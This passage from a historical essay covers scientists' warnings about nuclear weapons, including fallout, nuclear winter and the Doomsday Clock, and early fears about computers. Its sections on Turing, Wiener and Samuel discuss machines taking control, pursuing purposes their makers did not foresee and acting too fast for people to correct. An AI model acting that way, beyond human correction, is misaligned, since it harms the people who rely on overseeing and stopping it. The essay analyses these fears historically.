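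The report stayed secret until the 1970s, so it could not persuade the public. It did harm Oppenheimer, whose opposition to the hydrogen bomb was among the charges against him when the commission took away his security clearance in 1954.

### Could a bomb kill everyone?

A few weeks after Truman's decision, Szilard said on a Chicago radio programme that hydrogen bombs could be built to kill everyone on earth. A jacket of ordinary cobalt around the bomb would absorb neutrons and turn into cobalt-60, which gives off penetrating gamma rays and loses half its radioactivity in a little over five years. That half-life makes it dangerous because it lasts long enough for the wind to carry it round the world but decays fast enough for its radiation to kill people quickly.

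The chemist James Arnold checked the claim that autumn. According to The Harvard Crimson, he estimated that such a bomb would cost $40 billion, about twenty times as much as the Manhattan Project, and would leave some areas relatively uncontaminated and some people alive. Arnold and Szilard agreed about the basic physics but disagreed over whether the dust would spread evenly enough to kill everyone.

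The *Crimson* was appalled by how calmly the two men and the *New York Times* had discussed this. It complained that placing "our collective death" in the science column made it a matter of costs and mechanics, when the question should have been how to prevent anyone from using the bomb. But the technical treatment the *Crimson* disliked was also what made Arnold's calculation useful, because it let other people check a frightening claim. No country is known to have built a cobalt bomb for use as a weapon. The idea lasted longer in fiction, most famously as the doomsday machine in Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964).

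### The Russell-Einstein Manifesto

Radioactive dust became a public issue in March 1954, when the Castle Bravo test contaminated inhabited islands in the Pacific and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. The philosopher Bertrand Russell then drafted a statement on the hydrogen bomb. Einstein signed it days before his death, and Russell released it in London on 9 July 1955 with eleven signatures, most of them from Nobel laureates.

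The manifesto warned that a war with many hydrogen bombs "might possibly" put an end to the human race, with a minority dying at once and most people dying slowly of radiation. This warning was more careful than its reputation suggests, but it was probably wrong about the main cause of death. In an October 2026 lecture announced in CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon estimated that explosions in populated areas could kill hundreds of millions of people, about ten times as many as fallout. He thought the effects on climate and farming, which nobody had studied in 1955, could kill ten times as many as the explosions.

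Russell and his fellow signatories asked governments to give up war altogether. They thought a ban on hydrogen bombs would help, but expected countries at war to build them despite any peacetime promises. Faced with the same danger in the late 1940s, Russell had instead suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control.

Governments did not give up war, but the manifesto led to the Pugwash conferences, named after the Canadian village where 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War first met in 1957. They could discuss arms control without committing their governments to anything. In the 1960s Western participants used these meetings to argue that missile defences would speed up the arms race. Soviet leaders at first rejected this view, then accepted it in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. The influence of the meetings is difficult to separate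 from that of ordinary diplomacy and the cost of the defences. The organisation is still active. Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) collects papers that followed a workshop in Stockholm that June.

### Fallout and the test ban

Fallout was easier to campaign against because it was already happening. Atmospheric tests released strontium-90, which behaves like calcium and passes from grass to cows to milk to children's bones. In St Louis, volunteers collected hundreds of thousands of baby teeth, and researchers showed that their strontium-90 levels were rising.

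In January 1958 the American chemist Linus Pauling and his wife, Ava Helen Pauling, gave the United Nations a petition against nuclear testing, signed by more than 9,000 scientists. In an interview quoted in *Out of the Nuclear Shadow* (2015), Pauling said that scientists had "a special responsibility" when public questions involved science. He argued that even tiny doses of radiation would cause cancers and birth defects across the world's population. Teller replied that, for any one person, the radiation was about as dangerous as being an ounce overweight.

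Both could be right. If fallout gave each of the roughly three billion people then alive a one in 100,000 chance of fatal cancer, each person could reasonably ignore the risk, but about 30,000 people would die. Scientists disputed whether very small doses do harm in proportion to their size. Regulators generally assume that they do, but the effect is too small to measure directly.

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Fear of fallout and the Cuban missile crisis the year before had both given them reason to act. The treaty still allowed underground testing, partly because the two sides could not agree on inspections, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. Fallout declined sharply, so the campaign achieved what it had asked for on health, but it achieved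 much less of what Pauling wanted for disarmament. Weart found that public interest in nuclear war dropped after 1963, although the arsenals were still growing.

### Nuclear winter

In December 1983 Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan published a paper in *Science* on how smoke from burning cities might affect the climate. If enough soot rises into the stratosphere, where no rain can wash it out, it can block sunlight for months or years. They calculated that a war using several thousand megatons could lower temperatures in continental interiors to between −15°C and −25°C. Sagan had already described the results nearly two months earlier in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper magazine, which led some scientists to accuse him of campaigning before the research was published.

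The 1983 model treated the atmosphere as a single vertical column, without winds to move the smoke or oceans to supply heat. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model and found cooling so much milder and shorter that people began to speak of "nuclear autumn". But a few cold weeks in the growing season can destroy a harvest, and Thompson and Schneider still thought the indirect effects of a war might kill more people than the bombs.

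In 1991, retreating Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait, which partly tested the theory of nuclear winter. Sagan, the theory's best-known advocate, had warned that the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt farming across much of South Asia. It stayed low, and the cooling was confined to the region. Sagan had been badly wrong about how high the smoke would rise, but this did not refute nuclear winter, because burning oil wells differ from burning cities.

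Research revived in 2007, when scientists used better climate models and simulated smaller wars. Le Page (2026), in *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer*, cites a 2007 estimate that a billion people could starve. A later study, summarised in Engineering Evil's *A nuclear conflict anywhere on Earth would cause global crop crisis* (2020), found that a war between India and Pakistan would cause a decade of cooling and severely reduce harvests. In 2022 another group estimated that a war between the United States and Russia would kill more than five billion people, mostly through hunger. But modellers at Los Alamos simulated the fires themselves in 2018 and found that much less soot would reach the stratosphere.

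The remaining dispute is therefore mostly about which targets would burn, how much fuel they contain, how much of the smoke would be black soot and how high it would rise. Toon, who helped write the 1983 paper, acknowledges that these points are uncertain, and the announcement for his lecture gives a range of possible deaths from none to everyone on earth. He notes that nobody has measured the smoke from burning buildings. A National Academy of Sciences panel recently recommended that several US agencies pay for research, but none of them has set up a programme.

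Nuclear war could also cause famine in ways that don't depend on smoke. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* argues that even a limited exchange could set off failures in trade, power and water far from any explosion. This makes a very large death toll plausible even if little smoke reaches the stratosphere, though the toll from such failures is no easier to estimate than the toll from smoke.

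Mikhail Gorbachev said years later that the research on nuclear winter had encouraged him to seek disarmament. This is some evidence that the warning mattered, though he had other reasons, including the cost of the arms race. The paper could have influenced him even if its temperature estimates were wrong.

### The Doomsday Clock

Since 1947 the *Bulletin* has expressed its view of the danger with a clock on which midnight stands for catastrophe. The artist Martyl Langsdorf first set it at seven minutes to midnight because "it suited my eye", according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*. Rabinowitch decided every later move until his death in 1973. After the first Soviet test, he moved the hand to three minutes to midnight. In 1953 he moved it to two, and the *Bulletin* warned that "only a few more swings of the pendulum" would bring atomic explosions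 from Moscow to Chicago. The clock's furthest setting from midnight was seventeen minutes, in 1991.

A board of experts on nuclear weapons, climate and technology now sets the Doomsday Clock each year, after consulting sponsors who include Nobel laureates. Rachel Bronson, then head of the organisation, said in The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock* that the time does not come from feeding data into a computer. In Esquire Singapore's *The Truth Behind the Doomsday Clock*, she described asking the experts to "set aside all nuance" and say whether things are getting better or worse.

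The Clock does not give a probability, and nobody can convert its minutes into years. In its FAQ, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists calls the Clock "not a forecasting tool" and compares its own work to a doctor's diagnosis. The comparison is generous, because doctors learn from what happens to their patients. The board has never seen the kind of catastrophe it warns about, and nothing less could show that a setting was wrong.

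The Clock is also a poor guide to short crises. On 24 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, the chemist Harrison Brown started writing an editorial for the *Bulletin* on a plane to Washington. "Midnight is upon us", he wrote, as quoted in Slashdot's *Doomsday Clock Panel To Set Risk of Global Catastrophe*, but the Clock did not move. The Spectator's *What's moved the Doomsday Clock the most?* (2023) points out that a few months later it was moved back from seven to twelve minutes to midnight. The board can defend this, since the test ban was a real improvement, but a reader who took the Clock for a record of danger would see no sign of the 1962 crisis.

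Comparing settings across decades is harder still, because the list of dangers has grown. The National Interest's *Time to Nuke the Doomsday Clock* asked how 2015 could be as dangerous as the mid-1980s, when the world had some 60,000 nuclear weapons. Part of the answer is that the *Bulletin* had been counting climate change since 2007, so the same number of minutes stood for different sets of dangers in the two periods.

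On 27 January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' board moved the Doomsday Clock from 89 seconds to midnight to 85, the closest it has ever been (*It is now 85 seconds to midnight*, 2026). The board's nuclear reasons included 88 hours of fighting between India and Pakistan, attacks on Iran's nuclear sites, China's growing arsenal and the lack of progress on arms control. It is hard to believe that anyone can measure the effect of these events to within four seconds, so the move is better read as a judgment that the situation had become slightly worse.

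AI came onto the list gradually. The 2016 statement mentioned it mainly in connection with robotic weapons, according to Fitzsimmons's *Scientists behind Doomsday Clock warn of impending Skynet future*. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is two and a half minutes to midnight* (2017) listed AI among technologies that might one day threaten the whole world, but described such threats as limited for now. The 2024 statement, *A moment of historic danger*, discussed AI in propaganda and on the battlefield, and the *2025 Doomsday Clock Statement* added that AI had raised the risk of new biological weapons. The 2026 statement repeated these concerns and warned against letting decisions about whether to use nuclear weapons rely on AI systems that nobody fully understands.

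In most of these statements, AI is dangerous because it could make a nuclear war, an epidemic or a breakdown of public debate more likely. Slovic and Lin (2026) similarly argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that existing systems could flood leaders with information in a crisis and speed up escalation. These dangers do not depend on AI resembling the bomb. In September 2026, however, the physicist Daniel Holz, a member of the *Bulletin*, directly likened AI to the power of the atom, as reported in Phoenix's *Only 85 Seconds from "Extinction"* (2026), a Chinese news article.

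### How the forecasts turned out

Some of the warnings were specific enough to check. In a 1960 address published as *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, the novelist and former scientist C. P. Snow said that without an agreement on nuclear tests, China and several other states would have a stock of bombs within six years at most, and some of those bombs would be "going off" within ten. He called this a certainty. In March 1963, President John F. Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. According to a 1954 article in The Spectator, scientists after Hiroshima had expected both sides to own large numbers of bombs within fifteen years.

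| Date | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | Scientists: both sides will have many bombs within fifteen years | By 1960 the United States had about 18,000 and the Soviet Union about 1,600 |
| 1945–46 | General Groves: a Soviet bomb will take 20 to 60 years | It took four years from Hiroshima |
| 1946 | Urey: military dictatorship in the United States before any bombs fall | Secrecy and loyalty investigations increased, but elections and civilian rule continued |
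| 1949 | General Advisory Committee: better than even odds of a hydrogen bomb within five years | The United States tested one after three |
| 1949 | General Advisory Committee: Soviet success within a decade is by no means certain | The Soviet Union tested a partial version in 1953 and a full one in 1955 |
| 1953 | *Bulletin*: a few more swings of the pendulum to midnight | No nuclear war followed |
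| 1960 | Snow: without a test agreement, China and several others will have bombs within six years | China tested one in 1964, and France had done so in 1960 |
| 1960 | Snow: without a test agreement, some bombs will go off within ten years | A partial test ban came in 1963, and no bomb went off in war or by accident |
| 1963 | Kennedy: perhaps 15 to 25 nuclear states in the 1970s | Nine countries have nuclear weapons today |
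| 1991 | Sagan: smoke from Kuwait may disrupt farming across South Asia | The effects stayed regional |

The scientists were most accurate in predicting how soon a competent country could build a weapon, which was within their expertise. Their forecasts of what governments would do with the weapons were mostly too gloomy, and knowing physics gave them no special advantage in making those forecasts.

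Snow claimed that statistics supported his mistaken prediction. He argued that if enough states make enough bombs, some will explode through accident, folly or madness. If the yearly risk stays above a fixed level, an explosion does eventually become nearly certain, but this doesn't show when it will happen. To be 90 per cent sure of an explosion within ten years, Snow needed a risk of about 21 per cent a year, and he offered no evidence for that figure. The condition he attached to his prediction only partly excuses the mistake. The 1963 treaty was an agreement on tests, but the arms race that he expected to cause the explosions continued.

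### What the absence of nuclear war shows

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, 81 years ago. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1 per cent every year, the chance of avoiding one for 81 years would be 0.99^81, or about 44 per cent. At 5 per cent a year, it would be less than 2 per cent. The record is therefore strong evidence against an average risk as high as Snow's, but almost no evidence against a risk of 1 per cent, which would still be alarming for an event that could kill hundreds of millions of people. Nobody would be alive to observe a record that ended in human extinction, so the record is weaker evidence about the risk of a war that kills everyone. But most of the wars that planners imagined would have left survivors, so this changes the estimate only a little.

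The near misses help explain how the record came about. In October 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the captain wanted to fire it, but Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, talked him out of it. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system appeared to show five American missiles approaching. UnHerd's *It's time for the doom mongers to clock off* (2020) describes how the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real attack would involve thousands, and treated the warning as a false alarm. In 1995, the Russian military mistook a scientific rocket launched from Norway for a nuclear missile, and President Boris Yeltsin had to decide whether to respond.

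These incidents are usually cited as proof that the world survived by luck. They may also show that the safeguards worked, since in each case somebody doubted the alarm and nobody fired. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might have had the same doubts. How much luck was involved depends on how likely each incident was to end in war, which no one knows. If ten incidents each had a 5 per cent chance of starting a war, the chance of avoiding war would be about 60 per cent. At 1 per cent each, it would be about 90 per cent. Historians also keep finding incidents that were secret at the time, so the public of the 1960s and 1980s faced more risk than it knew.

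The warnings may have reduced the danger. A warning that prevents a disaster looks like a false alarm afterwards. But any forecaster whose prediction failed can claim that the warning prevented the disaster, so the claim needs evidence that a warning changed what somebody did. For nuclear war as a whole, that evidence is thin, because fear of retaliation would have restrained leaders even if scientists had said nothing. The world's nuclear stockpile also kept growing until 1986, through four decades of warnings.

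There is a better case that the warnings helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Many people shared Kennedy's fear of 25 nuclear states, and governments responded with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most countries promised not to build bombs in return for help with nuclear power. American security guarantees and the expense of a weapons programme also discouraged them. But Sweden had the scientists, the reactors and a secret research programme, and it gave up the bomb and signed the treaty after a long public argument in which opponents used many of the atomic scientists' points.

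## Early computers and the atomic bomb, 1945 to 1999

In February 1946, six months after Hiroshima, the United States Army showed the press ENIAC, one of the first general-purpose electronic computers. The army had funded ENIAC to calculate the paths of artillery shells, but its first large job, begun in secret in December 1945, was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb. Newspaper readers therefore learned about atomic weapons and computers within a year. Some people soon claimed that computers were like the bomb. Others worried that computers would help design atomic weapons or guide them to their targets, a concern that does not depend on any likeness between the two.

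### The "electronic brain"

On 31 October 1946 Lord Mountbatten, who had commanded Allied forces in South East Asia, spoke to some 450 radio engineers and guests at the Savoy Hotel in London. He had trained as a wireless specialist and was the new president of their society, which printed the speech in its journal (British Institution of Radio Engineers, 1946). He predicted an "electronic brain" that would run machinery much as the automatic part of the human brain runs breathing and balance. He said ENIAC had 18,000 valves, used as much power as 100 electric heaters, and solved in four seconds a problem that took a mathematician ten days. He predicted that newer machines would exercise choice and judgment, and that one might even play "a rather mediocre game of chess".

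Mountbatten called this a revolution of the mind. In the industrial revolution people had released new forces before they had learned to direct them, and if that happened again, he said, "only disaster can result". He was comparing computers with the steam engine, though his warning sounded like those of the atomic scientists. He mentioned Hiroshima only in passing, to say that he was thinking of the other things scientists had done for the war. But he shared the atomic scientists' view of responsibility. According to the New Zealand Press's *An "Electronic Brain"* (1946), he accused scientists of washing their hands of the results of their discoveries, and called this attitude anti-social.

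The physicist Douglas Hartree, who had used ENIAC, wrote to The Times a week later to object to the term "electronic brain" (Gonçalves, *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, 2024). The term survived, and in October 1948 the pulp magazine *Amazing Stories* introduced Alexander Blade's *The Brain* (1948) with a line about a mechanical brain that was America's greatest weapon, "greater than the Atom Bomb". In the story, the brain fills a mountain and then comes to life. A surgeon explains in the opening chapters that the project began when he wrote to the president, warning that human minds were too fragile for atomic war. The story borrows from the Manhattan Project, including the letter to the president and the secret city in the desert. The magazine's line was written to sell copies, so it is poor evidence of what anyone believed, but it suggests that by 1948 the bomb was the obvious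 standard for judging how powerful a machine was.

In late 1950 Britain's National Physical Laboratory displayed the Pilot ACE, a smaller version of a computer that the mathematician Alan Turing had designed. Oxford University Press' *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* quotes an unnamed newspaper that called the machine "pretty nearly as frightening as the atom bomb". It also quotes warnings from the period that "the controlled monster" would become "the monster in control" and reduce people to "degenerate serfs".

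Other newspaper coverage was calmer. The Wanganui Chronicle's *Sums Made Easy* (1950) said the machine could do a calculation in a quarter of an hour that would fill half a million sheets of paper by hand. The way the Pilot ACE was later used was closer to this description. It cost about £50,000 and by 1954 had earned more than £240,000 from work on crystals, aircraft and the paths of bombs, according to Google Arts & Culture.

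### Turing on the hopes and the fears

Turing made fun of people who expected too much of computers and of people who were afraid of them. He thought a machine might write poetry, but said that another machine would appreciate its sonnets better than a person would. In a talk in about 1951 he said that thinking machines would never die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so people should expect them to take control eventually, as in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*. Butler, a Victorian novelist, had expressed the fear of being ruled by machines in 1863, more than eighty years before the bomb. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018) quotes his suggestion that man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man".

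In an interpretation published by Oxford University Press, Turing's darker remarks mocked people who were afraid. The main example comes from his BBC talk of May 1951, *Can Digital Computers Think?* Turing said that people would, as a species, feel greatly humbled even if they kept the machines in their place by "turning off the power at strategic moments". He added that people faced a similar humiliation from the pig or the rat.

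After the quoted passage, Turing said that nobody worries about pigs and rats because people have lived with them for so long without their getting much cleverer, whereas "this new danger is much closer". He thought that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within a thousand years. He called it "remote but not astronomically remote" and said it could give people anxiety. Gonçalves (2023) argues in *Irony with a Point* that Turing's jokes were satire with a serious purpose, aimed especially at intellectuals who were afraid of losing their position. This reading fits the whole passage better, because Turing uses the joke about pigs to ridicule human vanity without denying the danger. Still, a danger that might be centuries away was much less urgent than the atomic bomb in the newspapers, and Turing spoke of humiliation and loss of control, not of mass death.

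### Wiener's refusal

The mathematician Norbert Wiener had a more direct reason to connect his work with the bomb. During the war he worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on aiming anti-aircraft guns. A shell takes time to reach an aeroplane, so the gunner has to aim at where the aeroplane will be. Wiener used mathematics to estimate that position from the aeroplane's path so far, but the army chose a simpler design. According to The New York Review of Books, the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki outraged Wiener and convinced him that computers and automatic machinery could lead to worse disasters if secret military and industrial organisations controlled them.

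In *A Scientist Rebels*, an open letter in The Atlantic Monthly, Wiener (1947) refused to send one of his wartime papers to a researcher at an aircraft company who wanted it for work on guided missiles. He wrote that the bombing of Japan had shown that providing scientific information is "not a necessarily innocent act", and that the physicists had ended up giving unlimited power to the people they least trusted with it. He thought that spreading information about a weapon made it practically certain that somebody would use it, and he called the guided missile a "still imperfect supplement to the atom bomb". He admitted that the company could get his paper elsewhere, so his refusal was only a protest.

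This was an early version of the project claim. Wiener said that he was in the same position as the physicists and should learn from what had happened to them, but he did not say that his mathematics was as destructive as a bomb. The comparison was close because the missiles were going to carry the bombs. His predictions were less accurate. Nuclear missiles became central to both superpowers' arsenals, but nobody has fired one in war. He was also wrong that guided missiles could give civilians no protection. By 1954 the United States was placing them around its cities to shoot down bombers, the problem he had worked on himself.

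Wiener made a broader comparison in *Cybernetics* (1948). The title was his word for the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He wrote that "long before Nagasaki" he had seen another development "of unheard-of importance for good and for evil", a passage that Time's *In Man's Image* quoted. Wiener argued that the first industrial revolution had devalued the human arm by making it compete with machinery, and that the new one would devalue the human brain, at least for simple and routine decisions. Eventually, he wrote, a person of mediocre ability would have nothing to sell that anyone would pay for.

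Wiener's mention of Nagasaki shows how important he thought automation was, but the harm he had in mind was poverty. He wrote that automatic machines were like slaves, and that free workers who compete with slaves have to accept the conditions of slaves. He proposed a society based on values other than buying and selling. His argument would be just as strong without the mention of Nagasaki.

### Machines too fast to correct

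Wiener's 1960 paper in *Science*, "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation", was about control. Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about past fears of new technology, quotes the paper: "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together."

Wiener argued that a machine that learns could adopt a strategy its maker had not foreseen. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had already written a program that played draughts and improved with practice until it could beat him. People could examine and correct such a machine, but Wiener pointed out that a correction is useless if it comes too late. A driver who sees a wall ahead may still hit it before the brakes work. Anyone who starts a machine that acts too fast to interrupt must therefore be sure beforehand that its purpose is what they really want. Wiener applied this to nuclear war, where a machine that learned strategy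 from war games would learn to win by the rules of the games. If those rules did not count national survival properly, the machine might recommend a policy that would win under the rules but destroy the country.

Samuel published a refutation in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will, so "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions a program seemed to have were the programmer's, or the program had derived them by rules the programmer had supplied. He accepted that a machine might one day rewrite its own rules or design a better machine, but only if somebody first told it how.

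Wiener's main argument does not require a machine to have a will. His war machine does exactly what its makers have told it, and causes a disaster because they did not realise what they were telling it. Samuel was right that his own program had no will, and Wiener's talk of slaves and masters invited that reply. Turing had already answered the claim that a programmer must understand what a program will do. In his 1951 talk he compared giving orders to a machine with planting a seed, which grows whether or not the gardener understands germination.

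A later accident shows how both men could be right. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on its servers but missed one, where obsolete code started running. The firm made millions of unintended trades and lost more than $400 million in the roughly 45 minutes its staff took to stop them. The computers only did what people had programmed them to do, as Samuel would have said, but Wiener's fear that people would be too slow to correct them also came true.

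Samuel also made an exception for networks of artificial neurons, which some researchers hoped to build and train by reward and punishment, as people train animals. Nobody would know the connections inside such a network, he wrote, so its behaviour would be unpredictable and might be dangerous. The largest networks then possible were closer to a flatworm's nervous system than to a human brain. If such networks ever became practical, he thought, people would have to study the implications much more closely than he or Wiener had done. Today's leading AI models are trained neural networks, so by Samuel's own account his rebuttal does not settle the question for them.

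Wiener explained why people should give a machine the right purpose but not how to do it. He also said little about the simpler precaution of making the machine wait for a person's approval. The drawback of that precaution is that people often use fast machines because they don't have time to wait.

### Berkeley's plan for inspecting computers

Edmund Berkeley proposed controls on computers, modelled partly on those for atomic energy. He had worked in Harvard's computing laboratory during the war and then helped found the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computing. His *Giant Brains, or Machines That Think* (1949) was one of the first popular books about computers, and its last chapter is about how society should control them.

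Berkeley considered the computer together with the machinery it controls, and called the combination a "robot machine". He thought that calling a computer harmless because it only produces information, which is "just an arrangement of marks", dodged the issue, because people build computers in order to act on the results. He retold *Frankenstein* and *R.U.R.*, Karel Čapek's play in which artificial workers kill all but one of the human race, but doubted that robot machines would turn on people of their own "free will". His two great fears were that the machines would cause unemployment and that antisocial people would get hold of the controls. Scientists had already used computers on problems about atomic explosives and guided missiles.

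Berkeley first described the controls that would be possible "if men were reasonable". He expected most robot machines to be privately owned and publicly regulated, like railways and banks. For military machines, his precedent was the Atomic Energy Commission. Congress had put atomic energy under the commission in 1946 because the implications were so serious, and Berkeley thought that guided missiles and automatic gun control had reached the same stage. He wanted the Department of Defense to keep all such work under close control.

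He also proposed an international agency, perhaps part of the United Nations, to inspect and control robot machines that affected public safety anywhere in the world. It would watch the factories that made missiles and automatic pilots, which would be easy to identify because these products took so much skill to make. Because computers could help design weapons of mass destruction, the agency "would need to inspect the problems being solved on such machines". It would answer to a body representing all the people in the world.

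Inspecting computers was more feasible in 1949 than it sounds, because there were only a handful of electronic computers and inspectors could have visited them all. If they had looked at ENIAC's work in December 1945, they might have found the hydrogen bomb calculation. But they would have needed to understand the purpose of a calculation as well as its equations, since the same equations of motion describe a missile and a rocket carrying a satellite. The plan also relied on computers and missiles remaining hard to make. Missiles broadly did, but computers became cheap and common.

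Governments later tried something similar on a small scale. In the late 1980s the United States sold India a Cray supercomputer for weather forecasting, under conditions meant to prevent its use in nuclear weapons work, but refused to sell a more powerful model. India responded by building its own supercomputer, which was running by 1991. Some current proposals for an international AI agency revive Berkeley's idea of inspecting what people do with computers.

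Berkeley called his plan "glaringly impractical", because people are not reasonable most of the time. He considered ignorance about computers the smallest obstacle and expected it to decline. Prejudice was a larger obstacle because, he argued, it comes before judgment, so new information does not remove it. Germany, for example, was one of the most scientific countries and had still become one of the most prejudiced. The other large obstacle was a narrow point of view. As people grow up, their loyalties expand from themselves to their family and then their country, and usually stop there, but the dangers of the new machines cross borders.

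He knew of no organisation with the strength and vision to solve the problem. He wrote that part of the United Nations might have some of the vision but lacked the power. The negotiations over atomic energy, which had reached deadlock by 1949, supported his view. He ended with a more modest proposal for a public body to provide study, education, advice and "some measure of control". It would combine an atomic energy commission with commissions for bacterial defence, mental health and robot machines.

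Congress created no robot machine commission, and Berkeley turned to persuading his colleagues. *On the Procrustean Bed* (Longo, 2013) describes Berkeley's speech at the ACM's anniversary dinner in August 1972, during the Vietnam War. He told anyone whose work furthered the military use of computers to quit. He also called it a "gross neglect of responsibility" that the ACM was not investigating whether uses of computers were good or evil. Grace Hopper, a computing pioneer and naval officer who had worked with him at Harvard, led a walkout.

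### Von Neumann's doubts about control

John von Neumann worked on the plutonium bomb at Los Alamos, designed computers that did calculations for the hydrogen bomb, and by 1955 was a member of the Atomic Energy Commission. In "Can We Survive Technology?", an essay for Fortune magazine, von Neumann (1955) treated the bomb as the climax of a much longer development.

Since the eighteenth century, he argued, industry had made energy cheaper and communication faster. Human reaction times had not changed, so people had mostly used the extra speed to run larger operations instead of finishing the old ones sooner. Armies, companies and states had therefore spread over larger areas. As long as there was room to expand, the world could absorb the resulting tensions, but now technology had reached the limits of the earth. Nuclear weapons could decide a war before anyone could devise a defence. Existing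 nations would soon be as unstable in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been in 1900.

On this account, other technologies resemble the bomb in how far their effects reach. Von Neumann expected deliberate control of the climate to cause a similar crisis, because no country could change its own weather without changing its neighbours'.

Von Neumann did not think banning dangerous technologies would help, because their harmful uses were too close to their useful ones and only a worldwide authority could enforce a ban. If countries could agree to create an authority that powerful, he argued, they would already have solved the political problem that made it necessary. "For progress there is no cure", he wrote, and he recommended patience, flexibility and intelligence. This is a good argument against expecting a complete ban, but partial limits have worked better than it implies.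 The test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which both came after his death in 1957, restricted nuclear technology without a world government.

He was careful about dates, saying it would be presumptuous to predict firmly whether war would come before 1980. His more specific forecasts were mixed. He wrongly thought energy might be free within a few decades. He also thought carbon dioxide from coal and oil might already have warmed the world, and later research confirmed that it was having this effect.

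### Parnas and missile defence

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". His Strategic Defense Initiative was meant to shoot down thousands of Soviet missiles in flight, partly from space. Computers would have to track the missiles and assign the targets, because people could not do it quickly enough. David Parnas, a software engineer who had worked on American military aircraft, joined a panel advising on the computing in 1985 and soon resigned. He said that nobody would ever have good reason to trust the software, though he did not object to defence work itself.

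An engineer who has seen a bridge hold ten tonnes and then twenty can assume that it will hold fifteen, but a single error can make a program fail in a case between two that worked. Programmers therefore make large programs reliable by using them and correcting the errors that appear. Parnas argued that this would not work for missile defence. The designers could not know what decoys and tactics the Soviet Union would use, nobody could rehearse a nuclear war under realistic conditions, and a real war would be over before programmers could fix anything.

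Frightening errors had already occurred in simpler systems. On 9 November 1979, screens at American air defence headquarters showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Officers checked with the radar and satellite stations, which had detected nothing, and recognised the false alarm within minutes. A defence that had to fire at missiles soon after launch would have left less time for such a check.

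The rest of the panel accepted that software was a serious problem but thought a better design could contain it. If each group of weapons could fight without the others, a single error would not disable the whole defence. Other supporters said that an imperfect shield could still be useful, since an attacker who did not know which missiles would get through might not attack. Parnas's argument is much stronger against Reagan's stated aim than against the smaller aim of making an attack harder to plan, because a country that cannot be sure of its shield will keep its nuclear weapons.

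Thousands of academic scientists and engineers pledged to refuse money from the programme, much as Wiener had refused the aircraft company. The government ended it in 1993 without building the shield, in large part because of high costs and the end of the Cold War, so Parnas's prediction was never tested. Smaller systems have since shot down missiles in combat. Their makers tested them repeatedly and corrected them after real attacks, which Parnas thought would be impossible with a defence against an all-out nuclear attack.

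The danger Parnas described came from relying on computers in a nuclear war, so he was not comparing computers with the bomb. The danger would be the same if computers were harmless in every other use.

### Virilio's "information bomb"

The French theorist Paul Virilio compared the internet with the atomic bomb in Le Monde diplomatique in August 1995, as the internet was reaching the general public. He wrote that instant interaction would be to information "what radioactivity is to energy", and that it would break up societies as fission breaks up matter. He saw mass unemployment and the relocation of jobs as early signs of this. He argued that every technology brings its own kind of accident, as ships brought shipwrecks, and that a worldwide network would bring one that happened everywhere at once. He concluded that the world would need a new form of deterrence, as it had after the atomic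 bomb. Elon University reproduces the passage in its database of predictions.

The comparison is vivid but loose, because Virilio did not name a process in society that multiplies as a chain reaction does. His conclusion about deterrence does not follow either, because nuclear deterrence works by threatening an enemy with retaliation, and nobody can threaten an accident. Kellner, in *Virilio, War, and Technology*, admires Virilio's criticism of military technology but thinks his focus on war made him one-sided and led him to overlook ways computers could spread power and knowledge.

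Virilio credited the idea to Albert Einstein, who he said had spoken in the 1950s of an electronic "second bomb", but he cited no letter, speech or conversation. Einstein's best-known warnings from those years, his television address of February 1950 on the hydrogen bomb and the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, are about nuclear weapons and war and do not mention computers. Einstein died in April 1955, long before the public could use a computer network, so the explanation about instant interaction is almost certainly Virilio's own. Without a record from Einstein's lifetime, the phrase "second bomb" is best treated as Virilio's too.

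Virilio's general accident has happened in a mild form. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Most organisations recovered within days.

### Which fears came true

No twentieth-century computer was as dangerous as an atomic bomb, except as part of a system for designing, aiming or launching one. The newspaper that found the Pilot ACE nearly as frightening as the bomb was wrong about that machine. The fears about work and thinking machines are harder to judge, because they either had no fixed date or were dated too early.

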